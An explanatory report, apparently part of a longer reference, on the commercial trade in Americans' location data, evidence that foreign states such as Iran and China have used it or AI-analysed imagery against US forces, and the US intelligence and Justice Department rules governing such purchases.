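The evidence on whether a buyer could still get data from US bases in 2026 is indirect. A year after the German file reached netzpolitik.org, its reporters found that Datarade was still hosting sellers of location data. By November 2025 the group held 13 billion records, including some from the United States, according to *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU*. In July 2026 Ingo Dachwitz of netzpolitik.org gave a talk about such data to a German privacy association, whose account, DVD (2026),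 describes the data as obtainable on the open market.

These sources suggest that the trade has continued, but they don't show what a buyer in 2026 would find at Ramstein or Büchel. Phones at those bases may share less data than they did in 2023 if troops have changed their settings. Michael Stokes, a former CIA official, told the Financial Times (*US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech*) that government employees often use their own smartphones instead of secure ones, or carry both. He has reason to stress the problem because he now works for a company that sells secure communications, but if he is right, a buyer could still find many phones.

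### From a reporter's test to a foreign intelligence service

The strongest finding from these tests is that the data is easy to get. A reporter who gave his real name and employer received billions of records after one short call. Sherman argues that a foreign intelligence service could have carried out the German investigation just as easily, and Datastream's conduct supports him, at least for 2024. American rules have since restricted sales to certain foreign buyers, but a seller that checks so little would have trouble recognising one.

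A small team could also do the analysis. The reporters identified people one at a time, using public directories and ordinary maps. A state could add stolen personnel files, informants and its own surveillance, and AI agents could now do part of the search for names.

The claim that a foreign state could use this data to strike American troops needs more support. The reporters worked with past records, and none of the accounts describes a reporter buying Datastream's subscription, so the seller's claim to provide data "almost in real time" remains unverified. The records from Germany were more than six months old when the first articles came out. They would be recent enough to find an intelligence officer's house or the gate a base uses most, but not a unit that had moved that morning. The reporters also had no access to a base's guard schedule to compare with the phone data, so they could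 only infer its routine.

None of the tests produced evidence that a foreign government got the same data. Germany's interior and defence ministries told the reporters that foreign intelligence services generally use all available means, including buying data available online. Meineck and Dachwitz concluded that the government is apparently aware of such purchases, but the ministries spoke only in general terms and gave no example. Kirsi Pere, a spokesperson for Hybrid CoE, a Helsinki research centre that works for the EU and NATO on threats such as sabotage, reasoned from China's and Russia's interests that it was "only logical" for them to acquire advertising data.

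Reporters can't tell from the files who else received them, because a broker can send identical copies to any number of customers. Proof would have to come from a source such as a broker's customer records, a defector, or a captured computer with the data on it. Datastream and Datarade did not answer the reporters' questions in 2024, so it is not publicly known who else asked for the German sample.

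Evidence of actual use has come instead from military officials, in reports that US Central Command acknowledged. *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (Satter, 2026) describes these reports.

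## Have foreign states used such data, and with AI?

The strongest public evidence that an adversary has used Americans' location data is a written answer that Central Command gave Senator Wyden's office on 14 April 2026, about six weeks after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran. Wyden's staff had asked whether adversaries were reported to be using commercial location data to target American personnel in the region. The command replied that it had received multiple threat reports of adversaries exploiting such data to "target or surveil" them. Wyden and 13 other members of Congress released the answer on 28 May.

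### What Central Command confirmed

The command said its Threat Fusion Cell had identified and tracked the threats in the reports, then passed them to the staff who protect each part of the force. The cell also sent those staff its own assessments of adversaries' ability to use commercial location data for targeting. Only the threat reports concern something an adversary was said to be doing.

Central Command did not name the adversary or the seller, or say how anyone got the data. It did not mention AI or connect the data to any attack. It also did not say how reliable the reports were. There were several, but each could have rested on anything from one informant's tip to an intercepted message. The command evidently took them seriously enough to warn its units.

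The timing of the reports is also uncertain. *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target U.S. Servicemembers* (2026), a press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, places them during Operation Epic Fury, but Central Command gave no dates and didn't mention the operation. Central Command was already worried about the subject before the war, when it issued a policy on the location features of troops' devices in December 2025, so some of the reports could be that old.

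In a September letter to the Pentagon's inspector general, Wyden and Harrigan (2026) wrote that Central Command had confirmed that foreign adversaries "have used" the data against American personnel, but the command had confirmed only that it received reports of this. According to Satter, the lawmakers asked for more detail before publishing the command's answer and did not get it. The Pentagon did not respond to his requests for comment.

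Wyden, who sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, may know more than he can publish. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Slayton (2026), in *US military disables ad trackers amid concerns over troops' safety*, that he releases letters like these to call attention to urgent classified matters. That is her interpretation, and nobody outside government can check it.

### Was it Iran?

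Sherman thinks the adversary was probably Iran, because Iran is at war with the United States. If it wasn't Iran, he suggests China or Russia, which have the technical skill and an interest in the war. His inference from motive and ability is reasonable, but he cites no evidence that any of the three obtained a particular set of records. "Adversary" could also mean an armed group, such as one of the militias that Iran supports in Iraq.

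Sherman also takes "commercial" to mean data that came through advertising systems or brokers. This is the natural reading, but it leaves open whether the adversary bought the data, got a free sample or stole a broker's file.

Slayton wrote in September that Iran and other adversaries had used commercial data to track American bases and personnel and, in some cases, to target them. He gave no source for naming Iran, and the two congressional letters he describes name no country.

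Officials have linked Iran to a different kind of phone data. According to Slayton, Central Command warned troops that Iran was using their reactions, photographs and phone footage to judge how well its attacks had worked. In July Reuters reported that some troops in the Middle East might have to hand in their phones because videos they posted online were helping Iran target bases, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military turns off location trackers on devices*. Iran didn't need a data broker for this, because the troops had posted the videos themselves.

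### Later official statements

The armed services added a little in the summer of 2026, when Wyden's office asked them to confirm in writing that they had switched off advertising IDs on government devices. The Navy's acting chief information officer wrote on 22 July that bulk location data "is frequently leveraged to track, profile, and target military and civilian personnel". That wording goes further than Central Command's by calling the practice frequent, but the memo was about phone settings, and the officer gave no example and did not say who was doing it. The Army and Special Operations Command gave a similar reason for their settings and described purchases of the data as a risk they wanted to reduce.

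Wyden and Harrigan attached these memos to their September letter, along with a defence contractor's unpublished report on how commercial data can reveal movements to and from sensitive military sites. They asked the inspector general to look for phones on American bases in the location data that federal agencies have already bought, and to reply by 2 October. No reply appears to be public. The search would show how much data on the bases is for sale, but not who else has bought it.

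### MizarVision

The best-documented use of AI on commercial data about American forces is by MizarVision, a Chinese company. According to *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces* (2026), a *Washington Post* report carried by the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, the company was founded in Hangzhou in 2021. It is not part of the Chinese military but holds the certificate the military requires of its suppliers. The Chinese state owns 5.5% of it.

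MizarVision's software scans satellite images and labels the aircraft, ships and missile launchers in them. In the days before the war with Iran, the company posted the results on social media. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, counted seven airborne radar planes and two communications aircraft among those identified at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. On 27 February, roughly a day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, the company reported seven F-22 fighters parked at Ovda Air Base in Israel and four more on the runway.

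The company also combined sources. On 28 February it followed a US Navy patrol plane from Bahrain to a part of the Arabian Sea where the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* was thought to be. It suggested that the plane was protecting the carrier, which would make the plane's route a clue to the ship's position.

MizarVision does not disclose its suppliers. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* lists three inputs that outsiders have identified: commercial satellite imagery, ADS-B and AIS. Aircraft broadcast their positions by radio using ADS-B, and ships do so using AIS. Anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up either signal.

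The origin of the images is in dispute. A group of Chinese scholars and former military officers said most came from American and European satellites. The American company Vantor said it sells no imagery to Chinese entities. Planet Labs, another American provider, said MizarVision was not a client and that it had checked that the firm's wartime images were not Planet's. Ryan Fedasiuk, of the American Enterprise Institute, understands that the firm buys many of its images from China's Jilin satellites. Airbus, the main European supplier, did not respond to the *Post*.

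None of these accounts mentions phone locations, advertising IDs or broker files. MizarVision keeps its suppliers secret, so nobody can rule out that it used such data, but images of parked aircraft and the aircraft's own signals are enough to explain everything it is known to have posted. Sherman, who has an interest in showing that broker data is dangerous, also describes the company's work as an example of open-source information and treats Central Command's reports separately. Any images that MizarVision paid for would be CAI under the ODNI panel's definition, but they are not data about people.

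A second Hangzhou firm, Jing'an Technology, said it had cross-checked ship and flight data to follow more than 100 American warships and record over 100,000 military movements in a few days. It also published what it called a recording of two B-2 stealth bombers communicating, then deleted it. American officials doubt that Chinese firms can break into such communications.

### Did Iran use the Chinese images?

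Some US officials believe that Iran used MizarVision's posts to choose targets. *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran* (Zwartz and Calderwood, 2026), a report for the Australian broadcaster ABC, quotes a Defense Intelligence Agency source who said that Iran's Revolutionary Guards monitored the images and that specific equipment the company had labelled then became a target. A second US government source confirmed that a classified assessment to this effect exists.

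The timing is consistent with Iran having used MizarVision's images. The company posted images of Prince Sultan Air Base showing Patriot air defences on 24 February and dozens of aircraft on 27 February. Within 48 hours of the second post, an Iranian strike on the base seriously wounded an American service member, who later died. But Iran had strong reasons to hit a large base full of American aircraft even without the pictures, and FlightGlobal considered it unclear whether Tehran had used them. The *Post* found American officials and experts divided over whether such tools pose a real threat. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suggested that Chinese intelligence might be using the companies to advertise its abilities after the American capture of Venezuela's president took Beijing by surprise.

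The US government's public accusation against MizarVision is milder than those against two other Chinese firms. The US State Department's sanctions notice, *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026), accuses The Earth Eye of providing satellite imagery to Iran, and Chang Guang Satellite Technology of photographing American and allied bases at Iran's request. It accuses MizarVision only of publishing images of US military activity. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* calls the accusations against MizarVision and Chang Guang vague, and suggests that their real offence was continuing to share images of the region after American companies had stopped at Washington's request. China's foreign ministry told the ABC that the images came from open sources and that releasing them was routine market practice.

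The evidence that Iran used some commercial imagery is firmer. The Space Review reports that Iran used it to direct missiles and drones at American facilities, and that China had bought some of the images and passed them on.

The Chang Guang case connects Iran's targeting to AI. In December 2026 CNBC reported that the company had used Nvidia chips to train AI to recognise military targets in satellite images, for a satellite it sold to the Revolutionary Guards, according to Political Wire's *Nvidia Chips Trained Satellite Targeting U.S. Bases* (2026). Iran used the satellite to target American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. Shilov (2026), in *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*, puts the number of chips at 16, which is tiny by the standards of AI companies. However, Iran bought a satellite, and its pictures show equipment and buildings rather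 than the routines of named people.

### Chinese files on individual foreigners

Two Chinese companies have compiled profiles of named Americans. One of them is Zhenhua Data, based in Shenzhen. In September 2020 newspapers in several countries reported on a leaked Zhenhua database with entries on about 2.4 million people. Christopher Balding, an American academic, had received the leak. Internet 2.0, an Australian security firm, recovered about a tenth of the database and found some 52,000 Americans in that portion. The entries covered politicians, military officers, business people and some of their relatives.

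Most of the material came from social media, news reports and other public pages, and Zhenhua said all of it was public. Some of the researchers suspected that part of it came from private sources but did not show that the company had bought broker data. The *Washington Post* reported at the time that Zhenhua saw the military as its main customer, but that there was no evidence that the Chinese government was using the product. The database is therefore good evidence that a Chinese company thought such profiles would sell.

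AI's role is clearer in the case of GoLaxy, a company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University described its internal documents. The company had collected data on 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders, and had built a system that uses language models to write propaganda tailored to its audience. GoLaxy denied collecting data specifically on American officials. The documents concern persuasion, and the data came largely from what people had posted online. Such a system can learn what a senator cares about from public posts without using the senator's phone records, though a buyer could add them.

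### Stolen records as a substitute

China has had less need to buy files on Americans because its hackers have stolen some of the best ones. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, disclosed the theft of background investigation records on 21.5 million people. Applicants for security clearances had listed their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and past addresses. American officials blamed China, which denied it. A broker's list of service members, in which the Duke team found errors, is a poor substitute for forms on which applicants could be prosecuted for lying.

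In February 2020, the Justice Department charged four Chinese military officers over the theft of Equifax data that included the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 145 million people. Announcing the charges, Attorney General William Barr said that such thefts could feed China's development of AI tools and the creation of "intelligence targeting packages". The charges covered only the theft, not any later use of the data.

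The fullest public account of how China used stolen data is Zach Dorfman's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* (*Foreign Policy*, December 2020). Current and former American officials told Dorfman that from about 2013 Chinese intelligence was quickly identifying undercover CIA officers as they arrived in African and European countries, sometimes as soon as they had passed through passport control. The officials believed China did this by combining several stolen datasets.

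This is the kind of counterintelligence use that people fear from broker data, but the officials inferred the method from the results. The hackers took most of the personnel agency's background files in 2014, so those files can't have been the source for the first cases. Dorfman's sources also did not attribute the identifications to AI. Matching a passport against a list of government employees is simple entity resolution that ordinary database software could do.

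Stolen and purchased data could also complement each other. Purchased location data can lead to a house, and an old, stolen clearance form may show who lives there, where that person works and which debts they disclosed. No public source shows that anyone has combined the two.

### Is the whole chain documented anywhere?

No public source shows a foreign state buying data on Americans, running it through an AI system and using the result to choose a target. Each known case lacks at least one of these steps.

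| Case | How the user got the data | About individuals? | AI used? | Evidence of use by a hostile state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat reports to Central Command | Unknown, but officials call it commercial | Yes | Unknown | Official confirmation that reports exist |
| MizarVision | Undisclosed; imagery, ship and aircraft signals | No | Yes | Anonymous officials, on Iran's use of the images |
| Chang Guang satellite | Iran bought the satellite | No | Yes | Press reports; US sanctions over other imagery |
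| Zhenhua Data | Mostly public web pages | Yes | Unclear | None beyond the firm's marketing |
| GoLaxy | Mostly public posts | Yes | Yes | Internal documents, which concern propaganda |
| Personnel agency and Equifax files | Theft | Yes | Not shown | Criminal charges over Equifax; officials' accounts of later use |

Central Command's reports and the Chang Guang satellite come closest to showing a foreign state using commercial data on Americans with AI. The reports involve data on people and possibly targeting, with no sign of AI, while the satellite case involves AI and targeting but no data on people. The two can't be combined into one documented case, because different parties may have been involved and the methods have little in common.

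Secrecy explains some of the gap. Any broker involved may not know who its real customer was, and the United States would not want to reveal how it found out. But within ten weeks of the war's start, Washington named three Chinese firms over satellite imagery and images of US forces, even though that also risked exposing sources. It has not publicly sanctioned any company for supplying Iran with Americans' phone locations. Officials may not have identified the supplier, or it may have been an American broker that didn't know its customer, in which case sanctions would be the wrong tool.

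### Would a state with spies and satellites bother to buy?

A sceptic can argue that commercial data, which is patchy and full of false IDs, may not add much for states with other sources of intelligence. Iran had help besides the Chinese imagery: the *Post* had reported that Russia was giving it targeting information on American forces. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth acknowledged that adversaries were passing on intelligence and said that "ultimately we move things around" in response. China has its own satellites, intercepts communications and already holds the stolen clearance files.

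The objection is strong for attacks on large fixed bases. Satellites can count parked aircraft directly, and the aircraft don't carry advertising IDs. A planner who wants to hit a radar also needs its position to within a few metres, and an image gives that more reliably than location data from its operators' phones.

Satellite images reveal less about people than phone location data does. Several weeks of phone readings might show whether anyone sleeps in a barracks and when it is fullest, while a photograph shows its roof. If commanders moved a unit from its base to an ordinary office block to avoid an attack, a satellite might see nothing military about the new building, but phones that had spent the previous month on the base would start to appear there. This would work only if the buyer had recent data and the troops kept using the same phones with location sharing on. Central Command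 imposed its strictest limits on location features on 28 February, the day the war began.

The low price is another reason to buy this data. At the prices that brokers quoted to the Duke team and the German reporters, records on 1.5 million people would cost about $15,000 and a year of phone locations about $168,000. Representative Pat Harrigan, a former Special Forces officer, told Reuters that America's enemies shouldn't be able to "pull out a credit card" and buy such information, though he described no actual purchase. These sums are trivial for a government that already runs satellites, and the data could give a poorer state or a militia a substitute for abilities it lacks.

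Buying is also harder to trace to a government than hacking. The Equifax intruders left enough evidence for prosecutors to name four officers. A purchase through an intermediary involves no intrusion for the victim to detect, and the broker has no reason to report a sale that looks ordinary. But the purchase creates invoices and payment records that investigators can demand, so a front company protects the buyer mainly until investigators suspect something. Fedasiuk makes the related point that Beijing can benefit from the work of companies such as MizarVision and still disclaim it.

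Commercial files, unlike stolen ones, are also kept up to date. An officer who joined the Army in 2020 does not appear in files that hackers took in 2014, and someone who does appear may have moved several times since. Even commercial data loses value with age. Galperin told Slayton that months-old records could still help an adversary but would not show where anyone is now.

Sherman argues that states with advanced intelligence services are the ones best placed to exploit commercial data, because they have the money, computing power and analysts to make sense of it. An intelligence service can also compare 3.6 billion rows of data with its own files. His argument shows that such states could use the data well, but it doesn't answer the sceptic's objection that they don't need it.

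Central Command sent its units separate warnings about commercial location data even though it knew that Iran could get satellite images and that troops were posting videos. This is some evidence that the location data would add to what Iran could learn from those sources. But military staffs warn about many threats that turn out to be minor, so the warnings don't establish that the data helped Iran hit anything.

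## What have US intelligence bodies said, and why do they buy the same data?

Central Command's answer to Senator Wyden concerned threats in one region. US intelligence bodies had been writing about the wider trade in commercial data for years, partly because they buy the data themselves.

The fullest account is the report of the panel whose definition of CAI appears at the start of this reference. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, gave the panel 90 days to describe CAI's role in intelligence work, consider whether existing rules protected privacy, and recommend how agencies should collect, use and share the data. The panel was not asked for an independent legal analysis and did not provide one. It delivered its report in January 2022. Haines released a declassified version in June 2023 after Wyden asked her to review it for publication, according to ODNI's *DNI Haines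 Statement on Declassified Report on Commercially Available Information* (2023).

### What the panel found

The panel had "no doubt" that commercially available information could provide significant intelligence value to American agencies and their adversaries. Most of its evidence came from classified briefings, and the unclassified examples were modest. The National Security Agency had used commercial data to trace internet addresses linked to a hacking tool called Cobalt Strike. Homeland Security analysts had searched a database of academic publications and found foreign researchers in the United States with previously unknown ties to their countries' militaries. Agencies also studied how disasters and disease affect the movement of populations. None of these examples depends on following one American's phone, so they do little to show why agencies need the most contested data. The panel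 urged the agencies to publish more.

The panel pointed out that no government would have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices, yet phones and connected cars had produced the same result. For example, a buyer could use phone records to identify everyone at a protest. Officials with access to other intelligence databases had already misused them to spy on romantic partners.

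The agencies' outdated rules treat CAI as publicly available, and so as fairly harmless. The CIA's rules also tell officers to prefer the least intrusive method that will work, and usually count publicly available information as the least intrusive kind. This can lead an officer to buy a file on a million people when a search aimed at one suspect would expose far fewer. The panel asked agencies to reconsider how they apply that preference.

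Agencies also disagreed about whether a phone's location trail without a name counts as identifying an American. Some had decided that it doesn't, because they lacked the other data needed to find the owner or didn't intend to look. The panel called this reasoning "unacceptably narrow". A foreign intelligence service would not have to follow it, and could use a people-search subscription to look for the owner.

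The panel first recommended that the 18 agencies catalogue the data they buy, because they did not know what they had bought. A survey of their purchases attempted in early 2021 had not produced complete or reliable results, and the panel had to work from samples. It wanted the agencies to record new purchases as they made them and to check later which data their analysts used. It also recommended common standards for deciding what to buy and when to stop buying it, and more precise rules on sensitive data, especially for bulk files and records that a buyer could easily link to a name.

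### Foreign buyers and AI training

The panel stated that foreign governments and their intelligence services could obtain CAI, but wrote less than a page about what they might do with it. Its main source was the 2021 Duke report, which found that three of ten large brokers advertised data that could identify US military personnel. The report warned that foreign services could build profiles of politicians, diplomats and suspected intelligence officers.

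The panel added that it had "not necessarily validated these examples" with the agencies. Its report is therefore good official evidence that foreign governments can get the data, but weak evidence that they have used it in these ways. It also doesn't independently support Sherman's warnings about foreign buyers, since he wrote the Duke report.

Among uses other than ordinary analysis, the panel noted that CAI could help build and train AI models. It was describing what American agencies might do, but any buyer could use the data for the same purpose. Training a model doesn't require names or recent records, so a file too old to locate a unit can still help train a model on how commuters, students or soldiers tend to move. The panel did not report that any foreign state had trained a model this way.

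The panel also said that a US agency could reveal itself as the buyer by asking a seller to remove Americans from a file before delivery, since US intelligence is probably the only customer that would want this. A foreign service looking for Americans doesn't have this problem, because marketing companies want data on the same people.

### What other assessments add

The National Intelligence Council writes the intelligence agencies' joint assessments. In an April 2020 memorandum on digital authoritarianism, it judged that China's commercial access to other countries' personal data, combined with AI analytics, would let Beijing automatically identify people abroad to target with propaganda or censorship. The forecast was about influence, not choosing military targets. The GoLaxy documents later showed a Chinese company working on something similar.

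The 2024 National Counterintelligence Strategy listed the kinds of personal data that interest foreign adversaries, including biometric, genetic and health data, locations, data from vehicles and mobile devices, financial transactions, and people's political leanings and hobbies. The list covers much of what brokers sell. The strategy also warned that hostile services could use weaknesses found in such data to blackmail people. But an adversary's interest in a kind of data doesn't show that it has bought any. The Justice Department drew on both documents when it wrote its 2025 rule.

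In its May 2024 *Statement on the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*, ODNI went further on AI. It wrote that adversaries now have increasingly advanced tools, some built on AI, for exploiting such information in ways that worsen existing threats. It named no country and gave no example.

The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, US intelligence agencies' yearly public summary of threats to the country, noted that AI "has been used in recent conflicts to influence targeting", according to Defense One (2026). It also attributed China's rapid adoption of AI partly to the country's "extensive datasets". That passage is about China's general strength in AI and doesn't specify whose data the datasets contain. Central Command's threat reports are more specific than these statements.

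### The 2024 framework

ODNI said that every agency head had accepted the panel's recommendations, and it published a common framework in May 2024. The strictest rules apply to "Sensitive CAI". Data in this category must come through a commercial transaction and contain either a substantial volume of information that identifies Americans or more than a trivial amount of data about sensitive matters such as health, religion or finances.

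ODNI also included records of activities that over time "establish a pattern of life", help to predict what someone will do, or "enable targeting activities". A month of records from the hypothetical phone at the Pentagon would meet all three descriptions. The agencies wrote these criteria to protect Americans from their own government, but they had in effect officially defined what makes location data dangerous.

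Before acquiring Sensitive CAI, an agency must establish that it has a mission need and legal authority. It must then assess the risks to privacy, make a reasonable effort to find out where the data came from, and decide whether the data's value is likely to outweigh the risks. The head of the agency or a senior delegate must approve. The agency must also consider safeguards, such as requiring a senior official's permission before an analyst searches for a known American. In an emergency, it can buy the data first and complete these steps promptly afterwards.

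Tracing the origin of the data may be the hardest of these requirements, because resale hides it, as it did with Datastream's German records.

The framework also directs agencies to consider whether a seller could see or reuse their search terms, which is a serious counterintelligence risk. If an analyst repeatedly looks up phones at one address in Tehran, the seller's log could show which people American intelligence is interested in. A foreign service might find that log more useful than the location data itself.

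There are exceptions. An agency may take a limited sample to decide whether to buy the full dataset. It may also use sensitive data for research and development without the full assessment if it notifies ODNI beforehand, has a review board oversee the work, and uses the data for nothing else. The research exception appears to let an agency train an experimental AI model on data on Americans' movements without first getting the usual approval.

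The framework doesn't require a warrant, and it places no limits on what brokers may sell to others.

### What became of the framework

Late in her term, Haines replaced the May 2024 text with a formal policy memorandum. *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*, a page on an AI policy tracker, records a technical amendment in February 2025, after the change of administration. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums* still listed the memorandum, with a notice that all such policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

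The rules have survived at least in part. U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026) ordered intelligence units to comply within nine months of 7 May 2026. Its definition of sensitive data is almost identical to the one Haines signed, except that it lists "sex" instead of "gender identity". The Space Force ranks general location data from inside the United States as "Moderately Sensitive", precise location data as "Highly Sensitive", and datasets that follow devices persistently as "Extremely Sensitive".

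These ranks give less weight to Americans abroad. A dataset with no locations inside the United States can rank no higher than "Moderately Sensitive" on that factor. A file like Datastream's, which covered only phones in Germany, could therefore receive a fairly low rank even though it included phones from Ramstein and Büchel. The rank is a poor guide to how useful the file would be to someone planning to attack American troops, though it may be reasonable for a privacy rule, since most people in such a file are foreigners.

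ODNI must also report to the public every two years. It declassified its first report on 15 September 2026, according to its web page *Commercially Available Information*. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, explained that the report was short but included new statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy, as well as some of the uses and spending. He argued that federal law enforcement should have to make similar disclosures. Many government buyers are outside the intelligence agencies, so ODNI's figures can't measure the government's total demand.

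### A plan for central purchasing

In April 2025 ODNI invited companies to help it set up the Intelligence Community Data Consortium, a central body for buying commercial data. It planned to begin with prototype agreements and set a deadline of 5 May for proposals (ODNI, 2025). According to Biometric Update's *ODNI launches IC data consortium solicitation to reform commercial data acquisition*, some sellers repackage similar data on several platforms, which makes it harder for agencies to judge what each product is worth. The consortium was supposed to negotiate for all the agencies at once and help them follow the privacy rules.

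*H.R. 5167* (2025), an intelligence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, had a section aimed at preventing defence intelligence agencies from buying the same commercial data more than once.

Central buying could reduce what the government pays brokers and make its purchases easier to audit. But if the consortium also stored the data in one place, it would create an attractive target for hackers. The theft of security clearance files from the Office of Personnel Management in 2014 showed how much a foreign intelligence service can gain from one government database.

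### Buying location data without a warrant

In January 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it was paying another agency, which it did not name in the published text, to buy location data collected from smartphones. It kept the American records in a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from the agency's lawyers, its oversight office and its senior leadership. They had received permission five times in two and a half years.

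Five searches is a small number, but it doesn't show how many people each search covered. The agency also set its own safeguards, and no judge had to approve a search.

The police face a stricter rule when they ask a phone company for similar records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone locations without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and that the police generally need a warrant for such records.

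Carpenter's records held 12,898 locations, or about 101 a day, far more than the five or six a day for the average phone in Datastream's German file. But each of Carpenter's locations placed him only within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. A broker's records may show which building someone entered, even with longer gaps between locations.

The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy commercial data for intelligence purposes. The panel took no position on whether this was correct, but it suggested arguments the agency might be relying on: people may lose some legal protection for information they share with a company, the company may be free to consent to the sale without asking them, and courts may treat foreign intelligence as a special need with different rules. *Carpenter* did not settle the matter,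 because the case involved no purchase and the Court expressly left aside methods used for foreign affairs or national security.

ODNI was more cautious. It wrote that agencies would collect persistent location data under the parts of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that require probable cause, in case *Carpenter* applied to intelligence work. That commitment concerned surveillance under the act, not purchases from brokers.

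*ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* (Baumohl, 2023), a critique for EPIC, called the purchases an "end-run" around the Fourth Amendment. Baumohl noted that the FBI's director had admitted that year that the bureau had bought location data derived from internet advertising. He added that the panel had left out products sold only to governments, so the government probably bought more than the panel's report suggested. More than 40 organisations, including EPIC, backed a proposal to ban the government from buying data that the Fourth Amendment protects. The House passed a bill with a similar aim in April 2024, but the Senate did not.

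### The 2026 dispute over AI

In February 2026, the debate over these purchases extended to AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

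The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal, and that a private company should not decide how the military uses its tools. It then declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI said in March that it had added wording to its own Pentagon agreement to rule out deliberately tracking Americans with commercially acquired personal data.

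Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as surveillance. If the term covers only wiretaps and similar collection, an agency could run a language model over bought location data and still say it was not conducting surveillance. Its lawyers could cite the Defense Intelligence Agency's reading of *Carpenter*. Anthropic objected that the law had not caught up with AI, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent this use.

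The dispute continued in July, when Patel (2026) warned in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gave it a powerful surveillance tool it could use against Americans.

The technical worry is the same for American agencies as for foreign states, because the method that AI agents used in the Swiss experiment would work for either. But an American agency can also arrest, investigate or deny a job to the people it identifies, while a foreign service usually has to recruit, blackmail or attack them. The public arguments on both sides concern what the Pentagon could do, and are not evidence that it has run such a model over purchased data about Americans.

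### Would rivals lose anything if the agencies stopped buying?

The agencies told the panel that they would be at a "significant disadvantage" to foreign adversaries without some access to commercially available information. In a 2024 statement, ODNI called the data "invaluable" and cited the commercial satellite images that helped the United States warn its allies of Russia's plans to invade Ukraine. ODNI also argued that agencies have to understand the weaknesses the data creates, since adversaries can often get the same information.

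This argument is strongest for data about foreign countries. China's ability to buy records on Americans doesn't by itself give the CIA a reason to buy them. The defensive argument is better, because an agency that holds the same files as an adversary can check what they reveal. Wyden, a leading critic of the purchases, used this argument when he and Harrigan asked the Pentagon's inspector general to check data that agencies already held. But that check would need only a sample of the data and a few analysts, so it can't justify buying in bulk for general intelligence work.

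Critics answer that government money supports brokers whose data adversaries can also obtain. Gravy Analytics, for example, sold location data to US agencies through a subsidiary, Venntel, and later lost files to a hacker. Those purchases helped support the company, though they did not cause the theft.

How much the market depends on US agencies is unclear. Advertisers, retailers and investors also buy location data, and phones would keep sending it to them even if every US agency stopped buying. An agency that stopped on its own would probably lose some intelligence without depriving China or Iran of much. The critics' argument is stronger on policy, because agencies that rely on brokers have a reason to oppose laws that would shrink the trade.

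In a 2023 statement quoted in AlterNet's *'Commercially available data' creates 'dual-edged sword for US government agencies'*, Wyden asked Congress to limit government purchases, put controls on the companies that collect and sell the data, and keep it from adversaries. A general ban on selling detailed location data would cut off American agencies too. The Justice Department's narrower rule restricts access by certain foreign buyers but leaves the domestic market, including the agencies' own suppliers, largely in place.

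## What does the US rule on bulk data transfers prohibit?

The Data Security Program bars Americans and American companies from selling large sets of sensitive personal data, and some smaller ones, to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, or to companies and people tied to them. It also sets conditions on hiring, service contracts and investments that would give those buyers access to the same data. The Department of Justice's web page on the program, *Data Security*, calls these measures "effectively export controls".

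### From the executive order to full effect

President Biden signed Executive Order 14117 on 28 February 2024, directing the Attorney General to write rules on foreign access to Americans' sensitive data. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. After a president declares a national emergency, the act lets the government regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Biden expanded an emergency that President Trump had declared in May 2019 over foreign technology in American communications systems.

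The rule's legal basis covers only transactions that involve a foreign interest, so the rule does not restrict sales of location data between American companies.

The Justice Department consulted on an outline of the rule in March 2024 and on a full draft that October, then issued the final rule on 26 December. The second Trump administration kept the rule, and most of it took effect on 8 April 2025. Three days later the Department published a compliance guide and answers to common questions, and promised leniency in civil enforcement until 8 July, according to *DOJ's Latest Guidance on the Data Security Program* (2025) by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The last deadline, for audits and checks on business partners, was 6 October 2025, according to *Protecting Data* (2025) by ACC, an association of company lawyers.

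### The Department's reasons, and what it says about AI

The Department of Justice (2025) explained in the preamble that it issued the final rule because countries of concern could use the data to profile service members and federal employees for blackmail or espionage, to support hacking and influence campaigns, and to intimidate dissidents and journalists. No existing federal law categorically stopped Americans from selling such data to those countries. The government committee that reviews foreign investments could review purchases of data companies but not purchases of data. The Commerce Department's powers over foreign technology, which it used for the connected-vehicle rule, did not broadly cover data sales. The Justice Department also considered the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 too limited.

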